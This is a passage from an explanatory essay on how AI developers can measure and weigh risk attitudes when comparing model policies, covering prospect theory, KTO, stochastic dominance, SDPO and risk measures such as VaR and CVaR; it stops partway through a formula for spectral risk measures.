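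Preferences between policies can easily differ from what judgements of single outputs suggest. In the mole example, suppose a person would pay $3 to get b instead of c, and $10 to get a instead of c. The fitted rewards are 0 for c, 3 for b and 10 for a, so a coin flip between a and c averages 5 and seems better than b. But suppose the person's utility is the square root of the total value, which is the dollar value of the response plus any money gained or lost. Then b has utility √3 = 1.73, while the coin flip averages √10 / 2 = 1.58, so the person prefers b. Their payments do not reveal this, because paying $3 to replace c with b leaves the total, and any increasing function of it, unchanged. More judgements of this kind would therefore not show how cautious the person is.

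The assumption is most reasonable when the stakes are small, because a dollar more or less hardly changes what the next dollar is worth. Willingness to pay can therefore probably help a developer choose between correcting a minor fact and improving the style. It is least reliable for severe harm, where people's attitudes to risk matter most. The theorem concerns the developer's preferences, but the labelers state the amounts, and they may not care about harm to strangers as much as the developer does. Each labeler also prices one answer at a time, so the developer has to account separately for how often users send each prompt.

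Decision analysts have long distinguished *strength of preference* from *attitude to risk*. Dyer and Sarin point out that a theory for ranking alternatives needs only preferences, but that people also feel some preferences more strongly than others. They call a function v that represents this strength a "measurable value function". If going from c to b is as big an improvement for someone as going from b to a, then v(b) − v(c) = v(a) − v(b). The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u comes from choices between lotteries. The 1982 paper *Relative Risk Aversion* formally separates strength of preference from attitude to risk by comparing u with v. If u is a concave function of v, the person dislikes risk even after we account for how much they value each outcome.

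*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report, gives an example. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. An AI assistant that knew only these values and probabilities would make the same booking for both. One could reply that Kate also values reliability, and so doesn't value the restaurants as Nate does. The assistant would then need to learn how much she values reliability, which a ranking of dinners would not show.

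Bouyssou and Vansnick's *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice* reviews the heated debate over whether strength of preference and risky utility are separate, then derives the exact conditions under which u and v are the same up to scale and zero point. There is also some field evidence that they differ. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both functions in two consecutive years for 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, and concluded that they were distinct. A developer who wants to know how people compare risky policies therefore probably needs to ask about risk.

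### Asking about lotteries

The most direct approach comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof: ask which gamble between a and c a person likes exactly as much as b for certain. Real answers are noisy, however. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people make the same risky choice again only about 75–85% of the time. Their method estimates utility from choices between lotteries W and Y and allows for such errors:

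P(W chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[E u(W) − E u(Y)] / σ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities in place of rewards, and σ measures how noisy the person's choices are. The choices determine only the ratio u / σ, because doubling both u and σ leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this ratio is enough to rank lotteries. The method works because a lottery question compares differences in utility, such as the difference between c and b and the difference between b and a.

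Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person choosing between money lotteries with prizes of up to $100,000. The estimates improved as the number of questions rose to 5,000, and improved faster when the method assumed that utility rises with money and flattens out. Fixing σ at a wrong value left errors that hardly shrank with more data. The questions also had to be varied enough to separate the utilities of all the prizes. With 200 possible prizes and 1,000 questions, the overall error was 1.62 when the questions were varied enough and 2.57 when they weren't.

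This was a hard test because the simulated person's choices were much noisier than a real person's. Utilities ran from 0 to 1 and σ was 10, so by the formula the simulated person would choose a guaranteed $100,000 over a guaranteed $0 only 52.5% of the time. In the test with 200 prizes, the largest error in u / σ after 1,000 varied questions was still 0.154, which is larger than any of the true values (at most 0.1). More consistent people should need fewer questions. But responses from a language model don't lie on a single scale like money, so each new response has its own unknown utility to measure, unless a reward model can estimate it from similar responses. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as a future source of data on strength of preference, but did not try them.

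Any method based on expected utility will also misread people who distort probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, introduced a "tradeoff method" that gets around this. Choose two fixed prizes, R and a smaller one, r, and a starting amount x₀. Then find the amount x₁ that makes a person indifferent between a gamble on x₁ or r and a gamble on x₀ or R, with the same probabilities in both. If the person gives the first prize a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, then

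w [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w) [u(R) − u(r)]

Repeating the question with x₁ in place of x₀ gives an amount x₂ and an equation with the same right-hand side. So u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), whatever w is. The method needs outcomes that the questioner can adjust finely, such as the money a user loses by following bad advice, and is hard to apply to whole responses.

A more basic worry is that people's answers to imaginary gambles may not reveal much about their preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices well, and that different elicitation methods give inconsistent results for the same person. Severe harms from a language model may also have probabilities of one in a million or less, which few people can judge by intuition. Developers could instead show annotators a batch of outputs from each policy, but a harm that rare would almost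 never appear in a batch.

### Learning from people who distort probabilities

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The value of a gain or loss x is

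v(x) = x^α  if x ≥ 0,  and  −λ(−x)^α  if x < 0

Kahneman and Tversky's typical estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), and an α below 1 means that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, and tend to overweight rare extreme outcomes. One common formula for the weight is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With γ = 0.69, a 1% chance of the worst outcome has a weight of 5.7%.

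In the earlier example, policy A always causes a harm of 1, while policy C causes a harm of 100 in 1% of its responses and no harm in the rest. Taking no harm as the reference point, A has a value of −2.25. A harm of 100 has a value of about −129, so with the true probability of 1%, C has a value of −1.3 and is better than A. With a decision weight of 5.7%, C has a value of −7.4 and is much worse. The value function alone makes people less concerned about a rare large harm than they would be if they judged by average harm, and the probability weighting more than reverses this.

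In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a learning algorithm ignores these distortions. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene the robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they simulated each action 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes. Five features described each outcome, including the number of collisions and progress towards the goal. A synthetic teacher compared pairs of actions, using either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the reward and the parameters of prospect theory together.

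Each learner did better when its assumptions matched the teacher's. With prospect-theory teachers, the mismatched learner still chose worse actions than the matched one as the number of comparisons grew. Tung and colleagues suggest that it accounted for the teacher's caution by distorting its estimate of the reward. For example, if a teacher avoids a 1% chance of a collision because they overweight rare events, the learner may overestimate how bad the teacher considers a collision. It would then misjudge actions that are likely to cause one. With the expected-utility teacher, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

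The results are averages over five random seeds, with no human subjects, so they show that a mismatch can matter but not whether it does for real people. The expected-utility learner also had to use a reward linear in the five features. Expected utility allows curved rewards too, and one might have captured some of the teacher's caution. Finally, the researchers scored each action by the teacher's distorted values, so a learner that copied the teacher's overweighting of rare events counted as correct.

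### What KTO takes from prospect theory

For language models, the best-known use of prospect theory is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced as an alternative to DPO. KTO does not need pairs of responses. Each example is a single response with a label of desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs up or down. As in DPO, the implied reward of a response is ρ = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much more likely training has made it. KTO maximises the average of

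λ_D · s(β(ρ − z₀))  for desirable responses

λ_U · s(β(z₀ − ρ))  for undesirable responses

where s is the logistic function, s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

KTO borrows the reference point from prospect theory, along with a value function that flattens for large gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the logistic curve because the original power function made training unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO is not loss-averse. After adjusting for the number of desirable and undesirable examples, the researchers usually got the best benchmark results by weighting desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones. They suggest that weighting undesirable examples more heavily may work better when avoiding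 harm matters more, as in preventing toxic text.

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people do not see a language model's full distribution of responses. This is true of annotators, but users collectively experience that distribution. In the comparison of policies A and C, probability weighting was the only part of prospect theory that made people avoid the rare harm.

KTO also applies the value function to ρ, a change in log-probability, whereas prospect theory applies it to x, an outcome that matters to the person, such as money. A thumbs down for a typo affects training in the same way as one for dangerous advice if the policy has changed both probabilities equally, so KTO does not model how a person would feel about a policy that rarely causes severe harm.

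Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that preferences between responses do not determine the responses' values under prospect theory. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change pairwise choices or the best policy, but it does change these values if the reference point stays fixed. With β = 1 and a reference point of 0, rewards of 0 and 1 have values of 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 3 to both rewards changes the values to 0.95 and 0.98, so the difference between them falls from 0.23 to 0.03. Pairwise choices therefore can't show how far each response is above or below what a person expected.

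KTO matched or exceeded DPO's performance on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call risk-neutral, cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. These are tests of ability, so they don't show that KTO captures people's attitudes to risk. A simpler benefit of the curve is that it flattens out for extreme examples, so training largely ignores responses that are probably mislabelled, whereas with a straight line, it keeps adjusting to them.

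### Copying or correcting attitudes to risk

Even if developers could measure people's attitudes to risk accurately, they would still have to decide whether AI agents should copy them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI agents. A *proxy agent* represents its user, as a personal assistant does, and should take risks as the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a product for getting good results, and its developer should set or tightly limit how much risk it takes.

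The case for copying a user's attitude to risk is that there may be no correct one. Nate and Kate choose differently, and neither is making a mistake. A user is also unlikely to trust an agent that gambles when they wouldn't. Most people depart from expected utility theory in Allais's choices, and many still do after thinking about it. An agent that maximised expected utility for them would sometimes do things they would reject.

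But some departures from expected utility are probably mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a real aversion to risk can be hard to tell apart from an error in reasoning about probability. If someone avoids a 1% risk because it feels like 6%, they are misjudging the risk, and may change their mind after seeing what happens in 1,000 typical cases. If they understand that the risk is 1% and still refuse, they are expressing a preference. The reference point causes a similar problem. If people treat the same harm as a loss under one description and as a smaller gain under another, then copying their judgements would make the ranking of policies depend on how the developer described them. It seems reasonable to correct errors about probability and effects of wording, and to keep whatever caution remains.

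It also matters who bears the risk. If an agent books a restaurant, the user bears nearly all of it, so the agent can reasonably take as much risk as the user would. If an agent handles other people's medical records, the user's attitude to risk is a poor guide, because the people who could be harmed have not agreed to it. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that developers can also face legal and moral responsibility for what a reckless agent does. For these risks, a developer has good reason to set a limit that users can make stricter but not looser.

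## When is one output distribution better whatever the attitude to risk?

Sometimes a developer can choose between two policies without setting a limit on risk or knowing how people feel about it. In the earlier example, policy A always causes a harm of 1 and policy B always causes a harm of 2, so a cautious developer and a reckless one would both choose A. *Stochastic dominance* identifies such cases. One policy dominates another if everyone with a certain kind of preference, such as preferring less harm to more, must find the first at least as good. *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) and a paper by Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy from the same year defined the two main versions.

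### Better at every quantile

Let X be the score of a random response from one policy, and Y the score of a random response from another. Higher scores are better here, so the score of a harmful response is minus its harm. X *first-order dominates* Y if

Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p)  for every p from 0 to 1

where Q is the quantile function. Equivalently, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given threshold. The main theorem is that X first-order dominates Y if and only if the average of u(X) is at least the average of u(Y) for every utility function u that never falls as the score rises.

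MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes, contains a short proof. If a number p is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and used for both policies, Q_X(p) has the same distribution as X, and Q_Y(p) has the same distribution as Y. If X dominates, Q_X(p) is never lower than Q_Y(p), so its utility is never lower, and X's average utility is at least as high as Y's. Conversely, if X does not dominate, Y is more likely than X to exceed some threshold. Someone who assigns a utility of 1 to every score above that threshold and 0 to all others prefers Y.

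This reasoning also applies to many people who reject expected utility. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst quantiles still finds X at least as good, because X is at least as good at each quantile. Someone who puts safety first also finds X at least as good, because X can't have a higher chance of the worst outcome than the policy it dominates. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) lists cumulative prospect theory among the theories that respect first-order dominance.

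Policy A first-order dominates B but not C, which causes no harm 99% of the time and a harm of 100 the other 1%. For someone whose utility is minus the square root of the harm, A has an average utility of −1 and C has an average utility of −0.1, so they prefer C.

### Better for everyone who dislikes spread

To rank A and C, we have to leave out people who like gambling with harm. Second-order dominance does this by adding up the quantiles, starting from the worst:

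L_X(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q_X(t) dt

X *second-order dominates* Y if L_X(p) ≥ L_Y(p) for every p. Dividing L_X(p) by p gives the average score of the worst fraction p of responses, so X must have at least as good an average in the worst 1%, the worst 10% and every other worst fraction, up to the whole distribution. For the three policies, the average harms are:

| Worst fraction of responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
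| 1% | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A is at least as good as C in every row and at all the fractions between rows, so A second-order dominates C. B is better than C for fractions below 50% and worse for fractions above 50%, so neither dominates the other.

The corresponding theorem is that X second-order dominates Y if and only if X has at least as high an average utility for every increasing *concave* utility function. With a concave function, each extra unit of harm matters at least as much as the one before. The proof uses shortfalls. For any target t, the shortfall of a score is max(t − X, 0), the amount by which it misses the target. If there are finitely many possible scores, every increasing concave utility function is a constant minus a weighted sum of shortfalls from different targets, with no negative weights.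 Everyone with such a utility function therefore accepts X over Y if and only if X has an average shortfall no larger than Y's for every target. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, prove that this is the same as the condition on L, because

L_X(p) = maximum over t of [ p·t − E max(t − X, 0) ]

The maximum occurs when t is the quantile Q_X(p). A distribution with a lower shortfall for every target therefore has a higher L for every p. The converse also holds, because the shortfall for target t is the maximum over p of p·t − L_X(p).

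Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, prove that three definitions of "Y is riskier than X" are equivalent when X and Y have the same average: every risk-averse person likes Y no more than X; Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever the value of X; and Y results from moving probability from the centre of X towards its tails without changing the average. Policy C is policy A plus noise of this kind, which lowers the harm by 1 in 99% of cases and raises it by 99 in the other 1%.

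They also show that this is not the same as having a higher variance, and a developer who penalises variance can choose a dominated policy. Suppose policy A always causes a harm of 1, while policy D causes a harm of 0 or 1 with equal probability. D first-order dominates A, but it has a variance of 0.25 and A has none. If the score is minus the harm, a rule that subtracts three times the variance from the average score gives D −1.25 and A −1, so it prefers A. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2000) proves that subtracting the average shortfall below the mean, with a weight of at most 1, never gives a dominated option the higher value. With a weight of 1, D gets −0.75 and A gets −1.

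Second-order dominance does not cover every reasonable preference. Concave utilities can disagree, as they do about B and C. A utility equal to minus the harm favours C, while one equal to minus the square of the harm favours B. Second-order dominance also excludes the value function of prospect theory, which favoured C over A when used without probability weighting.

### Dominance from a ranking alone

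First-order dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can check it without knowing how much better one response is than another. When the possible responses are ranked from best to worst, one policy dominates another if it puts at least as much probability on the best response, on the best two together, on the best three, and so on. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* uses the term "set dominance orderings" for relations like this one, which compare probabilities on a family of sets.

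In the earlier example about a mole, response a was a correct assessment, b was advice to see a doctor and c was false reassurance. The average utility of any policy is

u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] · P(a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] · P(a)

Neither bracket can be negative if the utilities fit the ranking. Raising P(a) and P(a or b) therefore can't make the policy worse. If one of these two probabilities falls, though, some utilities that fit the ranking will make the policy worse, because nearly all the difference in utility could lie at that step. Here are a reference policy and two possible updates:

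| Policy | a | b | c | P(a) | P(a or b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Modest update | 40% | 45% | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| Bold update | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The modest update dominates the reference policy. The bold update gives many more correct assessments but also more false reassurance. If a has a utility of 1 and c has a utility of 0, the bold update is better than the reference policy only if the utility of b is below 0.8, and a ranking doesn't show whether it is. Developers don't need to know the utility of b if they make only dominating changes.

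### Improving a policy for every user

People also disagree about the ranking itself, so training on their pooled judgements can help the majority at the expense of everyone else. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) propose SDPO, which searches for a policy that dominates the initial one under every user's ranking.

The method relies on the fact that if every user ranks response y′ at least as high as response y, moving probability from y to y′ preserves dominance for all of them. Suppose one user ranks the mole responses a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c. Both put c last, so probability can move from c to a or b, but moving it between a and b would harm one of them.

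In training, SDPO samples a set of outputs from the initial policy and collects each user's ranking of them. It then goes through the users in random order. At each user's turn, it moves probability to that user's favourite output from any outputs that all users rank lower. In the mole example, the probability on c goes to a or b, depending on whose turn comes first. The result is a target distribution π*, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

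Σᵢ π*(yᵢ) log π(yᵢ)

by reinforcement learning. This moves the policy towards the target without estimating anyone's reward.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that has to cross a flat space to reach a goal. Both rankers preferred shorter routes, but one also wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions, which the other didn't care about. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. They compared SDPO with RM, which trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards with a bonus for varied routes, and with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which used pairwise preferences without assuming a reward.

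| Measure | RM | SPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain, ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Reward gain, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Gain in an equal mix of both rewards | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Dominance, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate over the initial policy, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate over the initial policy, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

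Gains are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward, so each of the first three rows has its own unit. To measure dominance, the researchers sampled 100 routes from each policy and counted the most one-to-one pairs they could form in which the ranker preferred the new route. A score of 100% means the new sample was better at every quantile.

Only SDPO improved results for both rankers, but its total gain was smaller than SPO's. SPO did better on the equal mix and far better for ranker 1. RM settled on one kind of route, while SDPO kept both kinds and some in between. The win rate of 69.2% alongside complete dominance also shows that a distribution can be better at every quantile without winning every random comparison.

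The idea is meant for language models, but the test used only one navigation task and two artificial rankers, with no language model. Farajzadeh and colleagues report no error bars. The guarantee covers the target distribution, which the trained policy only approximates, as the 98.8% shows. The method also doesn't rank outputs that never appear in the samples, such as very rare harms.

Requiring unanimity could become a bigger problem with more users. If ten people ranked outputs independently and at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Real users agree more often than that, but a single careless or malicious ranker could still block changes that everyone else wants.

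### When neither policy dominates

Most pairs of policies will probably resemble B and C, with each better in some part of the distribution. The useful assistant in an earlier example was slightly more likely to give a catastrophic response than one that refuses everything, so it can't dominate in either order, however much better its other answers are. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out that a relation that leaves some pairs unranked can't serve as a general criterion for the best option, and they extend the relation so that any two distributions can be compared.

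A developer can instead use dominance to decide when to stop improving a policy. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies with several scores, such as speed and safety. Under certain conditions, its algorithm reaches a policy that no other policy in the same class improves on by more than a small margin. Many policies may meet this standard, and choosing among them still requires an attitude to risk.

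Another response is to allow small violations. Leshno and Levy (2002) introduced *almost stochastic dominance* in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* because a tiny violation can prevent dominance even when only people with extreme utilities would object. In the first-order version, X almost dominates Y if at most a fraction ε of the area between their quantile curves lies where X is worse, for some chosen ε below one half.

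C is better than B by 2 in 99% of the quantiles and worse by 98 in the other 1%. The areas are 1.98 and 0.98, so the violation is 0.98 / 2.96 = 33%. C is therefore better than B for everyone whose utility is at most 1/0.33 − 1, or about two, times as steep at its steepest point as at its shallowest, which means that no unit of harm matters to them more than about twice as much as any other.

Choosing ε therefore means choosing whose preferences to ignore. A rule with ε just below one half excludes everyone whose utility is noticeably curved, so X almost dominates Y whenever its average is clearly higher. A stricter ε of 1% allows one unit of harm to matter up to 99 times as much as another. Suppose a second policy causes a harm of 10,000 once in a million responses and no harm otherwise. Compared with policy A, it is worse in an area of about 0.01 and better in an area of about 1, so it almost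 dominates A even at this ε. Someone who objects to the second policy because a harm of 10,000 means a death would count as extreme.

Almost-dominance is more useful for handling sampling error. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies relaxed versions of both orders to comparisons between models, because a finite sample can hardly establish an inequality at every quantile. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's theorem about the second-order version and offers a corrected definition. *Almost Dominance* (2023) defines a coefficient that measures how close two distributions come to dominance of any order, so a developer can report the size of the violation instead of choosing ε in advance.

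### Adding background noise

A user who risks money on an assistant's advice also faces other risks, such as losing their job or their house changing in value, and these can change which policy dominates. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X has a higher average than Y, some random amount Z, independent of both, makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. Conversely, if Z has a finite average, X + Z can strictly dominate Y + Z only if X has the higher average.

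The proof starts from the cumulative distribution functions F_X and F_Y, which give the probability of a score at or below each level t. The difference F_Y(t) − F_X(t) may be negative at some levels, but its total over all levels is positive because it equals the amount by which X's average score exceeds Y's. Adding noise replaces the difference at each level with a weighted average of the differences at all levels. If the noise is spread widely enough, the weights are nearly equal and the weighted average is positive.

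Far from the centre, however, the weights can be very unequal. The noise must therefore have thick tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off slowly. Normal (bell-shaped) noise isn't enough in general, and neither is noise with a maximum size. Pomatto and colleagues use noise that is almost always normal but occasionally includes an extra term with thick tails.

They calculate how much noise is enough for accepting a gamble to dominate rejecting it. The noise needs a standard deviation of $3,525 for an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, and $4,551 for an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. They consider noise of this size plausible, given how much incomes and house prices vary.

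Much less noise can be enough for B and C. Suppose the background harm follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, with a standard deviation of 141. A direct calculation shows that C then first-order dominates B. For any level above 100, the probability that total harm exceeds it is only 0.3% lower under C than under B, but anyone who cares only about total harm and respects dominance should still choose C.

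This weakens the case for caution when stakes are small compared with the rest of a person's life. The argument is less convincing for severe harm. The theorem requires the policy's harm to be independent of the background and to add to it in the same units. That is plausible for a modest loss of money, but not for a death or a data leak that affects every user at once. Developers may also feel more responsible for harm their own system causes than for harm that happens anyway.

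When the distributions have thick tails, the theorem also leaves out the people who worry most about extreme losses. If each extra unit of harm matters to someone a fixed percentage more than the one before, and that percentage is high enough, their average utility is minus infinity under both policies, so it can't show which policy is better.

### Dominance across prompts

So far, each distribution has come from a single prompt, or the prompts have played no role. In practice, developers often pool scores from many prompts. Melnyk and colleagues, for example, define their training constraint on prompt–response pairs from the whole dataset. A pooled comparison can hide a worse result on an important prompt. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and each policy always gives the same answer to each:

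| Score | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a recipe | 4 | 9 |
| Question about a drug interaction | 8 | 5 |
| Lower half of pooled scores | 4 | 5 |
| Upper half of pooled scores | 8 | 9 |

The new policy has higher pooled scores at every quantile, so it first-order dominates the old one, but its medical answer, about a drug interaction, is worse. The pooled comparison doesn't show this because it matches the new medical answer with the old recipe, and the new recipe with the old medical answer.

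If a score of 8 were equally valuable on both prompts, this would still be a good reason to choose the new policy. Reward models trained on comparisons don't guarantee that, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If we add 6 to both recipe scores, the old policy's scores become 10 and 8, the new policy's become 15 and 5, and the new policy no longer dominates. The difference between the two averages is still 1, so the arbitrary constants can change pooled dominance but not the difference in average reward.

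A stricter test requires dominance on each prompt separately. The constants then don't matter, and the new policy is at least as good for any increasing utility on each prompt and any weighting of the prompts. A policy that passes this test also dominates in the pooled scores, because the pooled chance of exceeding a threshold is an average of the chances on each prompt.

But a model fails this test if it gives a slightly worse answer to even one unimportant prompt, and running the test requires many responses to every prompt. A developer could instead pool the scores within groups of prompts, such as all medical questions, and require dominance in each group. This would catch the drug-interaction problem above, but it could still miss one dangerous medical answer if others improved.

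## How can rare severe harm be weighed against average harm?

Dominance doesn't settle every choice. In the running example, policy B always causes a harm of 2, while policy C causes a harm of 100 in 1% of its responses and none in the rest. C causes half as much harm on average, but only C can cause severe harm. A developer choosing between them needs a rule for how much the rare harm counts. Cautious rules work in two main ways. Some count severe harms more than in proportion to their size. Others leave the harm values unchanged and give extra weight to the policy's worst outcomes.

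### Stretching the scale

To stretch the scale, the developer assigns each amount of harm x a badness d(x) that rises faster and faster as x grows, then ranks policies by their average badness. This is ordinary expected utility, with a utility of −d(x). If d(x) = x^k, B has an average badness of 2^k and C has 0.01 × 100^k. C is better when k = 1, the two are equal when k is about 1.18, and B is better for any larger k. At the crossover, a harm of 100 is about 226 times as bad as a harm of 1, so a fairly mild stretch reverses the ranking.

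The argument for this approach is that an extra dollar or unit of harm can matter more at one point on the scale than at another. Philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* gives the example of Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. She prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100 because the second $50 is worth so little to her. Similarly, a user who loses $100 through bad advice may have to skip a few meals out, while one who loses $10,000 may lose their home, which is more than a hundred times as bad.

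Alice's reason concerns only what each amount of money does for her, which doesn't depend on the odds. Her preferences therefore satisfy the independence axiom, which means that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

### Reweighting outcomes by rank

Buchak contrasts Alice with Bob, who would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. Like the earlier coffee drinker who wants to be sure of one cup, Bob is cautious because of the gamble as a whole.

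If we represent Bob by replacing each outcome's probability with a decision weight, improving a policy can raise its weighted harm. With the weighting formula from prospect theory, a 1% chance has a weight of 5.7% and a 0.5% chance has a weight of 4.2%. Suppose a developer improves C slightly, so that half of its harmful responses cause a harm of 99 instead of 100. The two harmful outcomes now have a probability of 0.5% each, and their weights add up to 8.5%, so the weighted harm rises from 5.7 to 8.4.

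In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this problem by ranking the outcomes and reweighting the probability of doing *at least* this well. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same form but uses a person's own estimates of the probabilities. Let the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The value of a gamble is

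u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function r of the probability of getting it, which rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of doing better counts for less than its probability, and the person is risk-averse even if utility is linear in money. With linear utility, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is then worth 0.5² × $100 = $25. In the extreme case, r is 0 unless the improvement is certain, so only the worst outcome counts.

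C's worst outcome is a harm of 100, which it has a 99% chance of avoiding. If utility is minus the harm and r(p) = p², C has a value of −100 + 0.9801 × 100 = −1.99, just better than B's −2. If r(p) = p³, C has a value of −2.97 and B is clearly better. When r(p) = pⁿ, a policy's value is minus the average harm of the worst of n independent responses, so squaring the probability means drawing two responses at random and counting only the worse one. Föllmer and Weber (2015) describe this interpretation for financial losses in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*.

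Since r never falls, raising the chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse, so the theory avoids the flaw in the simpler approach. It also allows the pair of choices in the Allais paradox. In the earlier version with excellent, adequate and harmful answers, a developer with r(p) = p² makes both choices if the utility of an adequate answer is between about 0.34 and 0.82.

Buchak's theory has both a utility function and a risk function. Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" of 1987 has only the risk function, and utility is linear in money. As the Experimental Economics Center (2006) summarises it, Yaari replaced independence with a *dual independence axiom*, which uses a different kind of mixture. In an ordinary mixture, some requests go to one policy and the rest go to another. In Yaari's, the scores of the two policies are averages taken quantile by quantile, so the worst 1% of one combines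 with the worst 1% of the other. Gambles with payments between 0 and 1 then have the value

∫₀¹ f(G(t)) dt

where G(t) is the probability that the payment exceeds t, and f is a non-decreasing function like r. Applied to harm, this makes the choice between B and C very simple. B is better if the worst 1% of responses has a weight above 2%, and C is better if it has a weight below 2%.

### Measures of risk

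Banks and their regulators have long needed to express a portfolio's risk as a single number, and machine learning researchers now use several of their measures. Let X be the harm from a random response, where higher values are worse, and let Q be the quantile function of X.

A *variance penalty* adds a multiple of the variance to the average:

E[X] + k · Var(X)

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the level of harm that at most a fraction α of responses exceed, or the quantile Q(1 − α). At α = 5%, C has a VaR of 0 because 99% of its responses are harmless. Its VaR would still be 0 if the other 1% each had a harm of a million. Föllmer and Weber describe VaR as the industry standard in finance, but warn that it can hide large risks beyond the threshold.

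*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average harm over the worst fraction α of responses:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ Q(p) dp,  with p running from 1 − α to 1

1% of C's responses are harmful, so its CVaR is 1/α when α is at least 0.01, and 100 when α is smaller. B's CVaR is 2 for every α, so C has a lower CVaR than B only if α is above one half. CVaR also equals the minimum over z of z + E max(X − z, 0)/α, which is easier to compute because it requires only averages.

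CVaR can also be interpreted as a stress test. It is the highest average harm that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the responses, if no probability can be multiplied by more than 1/α. With α = 10%, the adversary can raise the probability of C's harmful responses from 1% to 10%, which gives an average harm of 10. Even a developer who is not risk-averse might choose α = 10% if they suspect that severe harm could be up to ten times as common in use as in testing.

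A *spectral risk measure* generalises this by weighting every quantile:

ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ Q(p) φ(p) dp

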